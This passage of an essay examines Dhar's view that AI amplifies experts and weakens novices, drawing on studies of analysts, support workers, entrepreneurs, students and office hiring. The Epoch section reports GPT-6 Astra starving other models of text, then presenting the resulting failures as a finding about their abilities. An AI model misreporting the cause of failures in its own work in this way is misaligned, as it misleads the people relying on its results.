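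Simply comparing companies that attract many posts with those that attract few could mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways that also affect analysts. Grennan and Michaely therefore used the length of headlines in USA Today. Short headlines attract clicks and imitation on social media, but a headline's length depends on how much space the advertisements leave, which has little to do with the company in the story.

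Analysts covering more exposed companies were more likely to leave the profession. Normally 3.9% left each quarter, and exposure raised that by 15%, to about 4.5%. The rate of departures by highly accurate analysts rose by 60%, from 0.7% to about 1.1%. Many who left took jobs outside research, such as investor relations.

The analysts who stayed began asking more questions on companies' earnings calls, and more complex ones. They asked less about sales and profits and more about things that are hard to measure, such as brand. They also went to 25% more meetings with managers and investors. Their forecasts became more accurate, but share prices reacted less to their recommendations. Grennan and Michaely infer from the weaker reaction that these analysts probably earned less.

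The change in questions is close to what Dhar predicts. The departures are harder to reconcile with his view, because he expects AI to strengthen the most capable analysts, and in this study it seems to have driven some of them out. Those analysts may have left because they had the best offers elsewhere. Social media data is also a rough measure of AI, and Michaely owned shares in TipRanks, which supplied some of the data, and sat on its board. But the results were similar when the researchers replaced the social media data with a count of how often bots downloaded companies' official filings.

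### What current models can do

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

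Someone still has to interpret the results when a machine does the analysis. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The Damodaran Bot made a similar mistake when it took the narrow range in its own sensitivity table as a sign that BYD was resilient.

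The Epoch results are less clear about who should ask the questions. In the earlier round, the models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. If finance is similar, Dhar's division of labour is partly the wrong way round, and people may be needed more for the steps after the question. The models did worse on a test of original ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains.

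None of these tasks involved valuing a company. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered, such as a basic chart-making task that it now partly automates, so the models' failure on all the remaining tasks is less surprising. The best average in the October round was 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude's 82% in November was a large improvement in a month. The evidence supports Dhar's claim that AI still needs an experienced person, but it gives little reason to think this will last long.

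### Risks for investors

Dhar told Sincere that if one AI became good enough for everyone to trust it, it would in a sense become the market, and beating the market would mean knowing when the AI is wrong. Dhar and Sedoc also worry that people could cause sudden crashes by connecting the bot to automated agents that act as soon as a company reports its earnings.

Such herding could be harder to detect because the bot checks its own estimate against the market price. If enough money followed the bot, the price would move towards that estimate and seem to confirm it, even if the bot had miscounted the shares. Herding would be weaker if users gave the bot different investment theses, since it would then reach different valuations.

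That flexibility can also mislead people. The bot gave Dhar and Sedoc convincing reports both for and against BYD, and they doubt that ordinary investors could always tell whether the story follows from the figures. Damodaran has already seen a cruder version, in which scammers made a fake video of him that recommended shares and invited viewers to join an investment club, with promised returns of 60% or more. The video contained almost no valuation. He pointed out that the scammers could have had an AI take his class, build a plausible story about the software company Palantir and put it into his spreadsheet.

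Dhar and Sedoc ask who is accountable if an AI loses a lot of money, obtains inside information without anyone noticing, or deliberately moves the market. They suggest that regulators may need a new class of autonomous AI investors, regulated like people or companies. But an AI has no money of its own to pay damages, so investors would still need a claim against whoever built, sold or ran it.

Some analysts may keep their jobs for reasons unrelated to skill. Damodaran's example is fairness opinions, in which bankers state that one company is paying a fair price for another. He considers them useless, but companies keep buying them to protect themselves against lawsuits. He doubts that Delaware courts are ready to hear a bot defend a deal, even if its work is better than a banker's.

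## Why Dhar expects AI to strengthen some people and weaken others

Dhar expects AI to divide people in general much as it divides analysts. In *Are You Obsolete?* he calls this split a bifurcation, between people whose abilities AI amplifies and people it disempowers. His argument has three steps:

1. AI's answers can be wrong or incomplete, so someone has to check them and push back.
2. Only people who know a subject deeply can do that.
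3. So AI amplifies people who know a lot and disempowers people who trust it blindly.

In August 2026 Dhar gave the example of asking chatbots for ten stocks to buy. He said an expert had to argue with the answer, while a novice might accept it.

An expert and a novice can use the same answer very differently, but the expert doesn't necessarily end up with better stocks. Dhar wrote in 2016 that people typically do no better than random at long-term investing. A novice may do no worse following a chatbot's tip than a friend's.

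Dhar's own career is also a mixed example. He writes that AI amplified his edge in the 1990s over people unaware of its potential. Some of that edge came from knowing about a tool others had overlooked, and this kind of advantage shrinks once everybody has the tool.

### Who gains when everyone uses AI

Even if only experts can correct AI, they don't necessarily gain the most from it. Suppose an expert answers 80% of the questions in a field correctly and a novice answers 50%. Both start using an AI. The novice accepts all its answers, while the expert corrects 80% of its mistakes and never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

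| | Alone | With an AI that is right 40% of the time | With an AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 88% | 98% |
| Novice | 50% | 40% | 90% |

With the weak AI, the expert improves and the novice gets worse, as Dhar predicts. With the good AI, both improve, but the novice gains 40 points and the expert only 18. So we should expect the split mainly in work that AI still does badly.

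Customer support looks like a case where AI strengthens people. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers who received an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better at the job. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a 2023 version of the paper, the estimated gain for novices and low-skilled workers was 34%.

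They suggest that the AI passed the best workers' practices on to everyone else. This complicates Dhar's argument, because he expects AI to learn from experienced professionals in much the same way. As it learns more from them, users need less of that experience to benefit from it.

Other evidence from customer support is less favourable to AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an AI assistant improved workers' conversations with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. It also disrupted the work of the top performers. Neither study found much benefit for the best workers.

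Running a small business is more open-ended work, and the results there look more like Dhar's split. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs would get a business assistant based on GPT-4, then measured revenues and profits. They found no detectable effect on average, but high performers did just over 15% better with the assistant and low performers did about 8% worse.

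Otis and colleagues traced the gap to which advice the entrepreneurs selected and how they carried it out, not to the questions they asked or the advice they received. This supports Dhar's claim that users need judgment to deal with an answer, but not his emphasis on asking the right questions. Part of the gap may also have a simpler explanation, since a business in trouble has less money to spend on following good advice. Results for parts of a sample are also generally less reliable than results for the whole.

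Some of the skill that users need may be fairly easy to teach. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a controlled study in education, calls it "AI Interaction Competence". It consists of stating a goal clearly, interpreting an uncertain answer, and refining it over several attempts. Light training and some conceptual guidance narrowed the differences between users without lowering their average performance. Dhar's kind of depth takes decades to acquire, so if a little training can provide much of what users need, the gap between the people AI strengthens and those it weakens should be easier to close than he suggests.

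Novices could still lose their jobs even as their work improves. In the table, the novice adds nothing to the score of the AI that is right 90% of the time, while the expert adds 8 points. An employer who asks, as Dhar did in 2019, how much value people add after the machine has done its part would keep the expert and drop the novice. The customer-support results are evidence against the idea that AI makes novices worse at their jobs, but they don't show that novices will keep those jobs. The expert's job isn't secure either, because the expert would add less than one point if the AI were right 99% of the time.

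### Exercise for the mind

Dhar advises asking whether an answer from AI will exercise your mind or make it lazy. He also recommends writing without AI, because writing produces clarity. Someone who tries to explain in writing why BYD's margin should rise, for example, may discover that they don't know.

David Gardner, a co-founder of The Motley Fool, objected that AI can serve as a copy editor. That seems a reasonable use, and it is consistent with most of Dhar's advice, because an author has already done much of the thinking by the time there is a draft to edit. A person who asks AI for the first draft skips that thinking. Dhar encourages his students to use AI as a sounding board and critic, which they can also do while writing the draft themselves.

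Some evidence suggests that drafting with AI has drawbacks. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were less able to recall their own arguments and had reduced brain connectivity during the task. A person who can't remember an argument will have trouble defending it, even if they understood it.

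### What Dhar sees in his classroom

Dhar's students already use AI during his lectures. One told him that when he didn't follow something, he asked ChatGPT and caught up before the class ended. Another used it to check a statement by Dhar that the student found counterintuitive. Dhar doesn't say who turned out to be right, but the second student, a novice who used AI to check an expert, is a counterexample to the idea that only people with deep knowledge can push back.

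Some of Dhar's students have also submitted better term papers, then used AI to explain their own work. If they needed the explanation, they had not improved as much as their papers suggested.

These experiences made him wonder how far off an AI "digital twin" of himself might be. It would guide a discussion in real time, adapt it to the audience, and work out at the end of each class how best to lead into the next one. He thinks AI might also be great at assessing students and coaching them individually. A student could ask it to play Damodaran interviewing a candidate for an equity research analyst job. An interview like that would also be a good way to test whether a student understood a term paper.

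For now, Dhar relies on his own experience to steer class discussions, and he finds that many of the most valuable insights come up spontaneously. He wonders how he will add value in the future.

An experiment at Harvard gives some support to his forecast about coaching. According to Strömberg and colleagues, Kestin and colleagues found in 2025 that first-year physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from active learning in class. The experiment is weak evidence that AI could lead one of Dhar's discussions, though, because introductory physics has settled answers, unlike the question of whether the car market will split in two.

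### Doing a task and learning to do it

The customer-support and Kenyan studies measured how well people performed while they had AI. Dhar's argument also depends on how people acquire deep knowledge, and AI can improve someone's performance while reducing how much they learn.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) showed this with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. As Strömberg and colleagues describe the experiment, students practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them direct answers. They did better on the practice problems but scored 17% lower on a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session, though they did not think they had learned less.

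Hamsa Bastani reaches a similar conclusion to Dhar's. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How does AI affect student learning?*, she worries that people who use AI as a crutch won't build the fundamental skills they need to use it well later.

Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 students who chose their own AI tools, aged roughly 12 to 18, in a county in central China for up to 30 months. Over that time, the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80%. For each student who started using AI, the researchers compared the change in scores with the change among students who never did. The difference is the effect of AI if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way.

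Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18%, and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, but after two years they were down by 24% for high school and 18% for college.

These effects are very large. The fall in monthly exam scores would move an average student down to about the bottom 8% of students who didn't use AI, assuming bell-shaped scores. The size of the fall is also surprising because total study time dropped by only 5% to 6%. The researchers suggest that practising on homework is an especially effective way to learn, and that students probably handed other schoolwork to AI too.

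The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they self-reported when they had started. Still, the two groups had almost identical scores beforehand, and only five students who weren't using AI had a comparable fall. Exam scores also fell by 30% among students who used AI for at least five hours a week, but by only 5% among those who used it for an hour or less. So AI probably reduced learning, though the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

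Knowing more gave students no visible protection, although on Dhar's account those who already knew the most should have been the safest. The top third lost 24% of the average score of all students, and the bottom third lost 16%. Because the top third started higher, these percentages overstate the difference between the groups. If scores followed a bell curve, each group lost roughly a fifth of its own starting score.

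How students used AI seems to have mattered much more. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81% finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, and these users accounted for most of the losses. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students got similar exam scores, although their marks before AI had been about average. They may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI, so making everyone spend longer on homework might not have the same effect.

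This is better evidence for Dhar's advice than for his prediction about who will benefit. It suggests that people who start with equal knowledge can diverge depending on whether they keep doing the work themselves.

The advice may be hard to follow because people are poor judges of whether they are learning. The Turkish students didn't notice the loss, and Strömberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which students thought they were learning less because active learning took more effort. Students who ask themselves whether AI is making them lazy may honestly answer no even if it is, so a regular test without AI would be more reliable.

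Dhar teaches adults, and some evidence from college students is similar. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a digest that the AI model Claude compiles and a statistics professor reviews, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million learning interactions in ALEKS, an online learning program. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, college students spent 26.9% less time on mathematics problems that AI could solve. The odds that they answered correctly when tested later fell by 25%. Fifth graders, who were the least likely to use AI on their own, showed no detectable change.

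The digest also covers a study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses exposed to AI, and the rise was larger where homework counted for more. If that pattern is common, employers will find it harder to tell from a transcript which graduates have the depth Dhar thinks they need.

There are also signs that students or schools can adapt. In the Chinese study, the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025.

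### Where the next experts would come from

Dhar says AI amplifies judgment, and his took decades to acquire. If bots replace junior analysts, as he and Sedoc think likely, fewer people will get the practice that builds such judgment.

Firms have a reason to let this happen even if all of them will need experienced analysts later. A junior analyst's routine work helps pay for the training that comes with it. Once a machine does that work, the firm has to pay for training that may benefit a competitor, because the analyst can leave as soon as the training ends.

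American employers have already become slower to hire for office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Most of this shortfall comes from employers not hiring rather than from people losing their jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

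The report presents AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. The timing is another reason for caution, since Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the core white-collar sectors began cutting jobs long before advances in AI threatened more widespread losses. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

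The figures on entry-level jobs are more relevant to Dhar's argument. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior work, but the drop is small, and the industries that adopted AI fastest may differ in other ways, such as how much they hired during the pandemic.

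The Burning Glass Institute warns in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that young workers could lose the chance to gain the experience they need to advance. It also sees AI opening new routes between jobs for people who can reach them.

If Dhar is right that AI will eventually learn judgment too, the shortage of experts may never matter much. It would matter most if AI could replace juniors within a few years but took decades to replace the people who supervise it.

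AI might also help juniors learn faster, if employers hire them. In a 2024 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report evidence that the assistant helped customer-support workers learn. The results from schools may differ because support workers still had to deal with the customer, while most of the Chinese students seem to have let AI do their homework.

A junior analyst who receives a finished report from the Damodaran Bot is in much the same position as those students. The junior would get better practice by valuing the company first and then comparing the result with the bot's, especially if they had to find out which of the two was wrong. In the BYD case, doing so could have led them to the missing shares. But a firm that trained people this way would give up much of the time the bot was meant to save.
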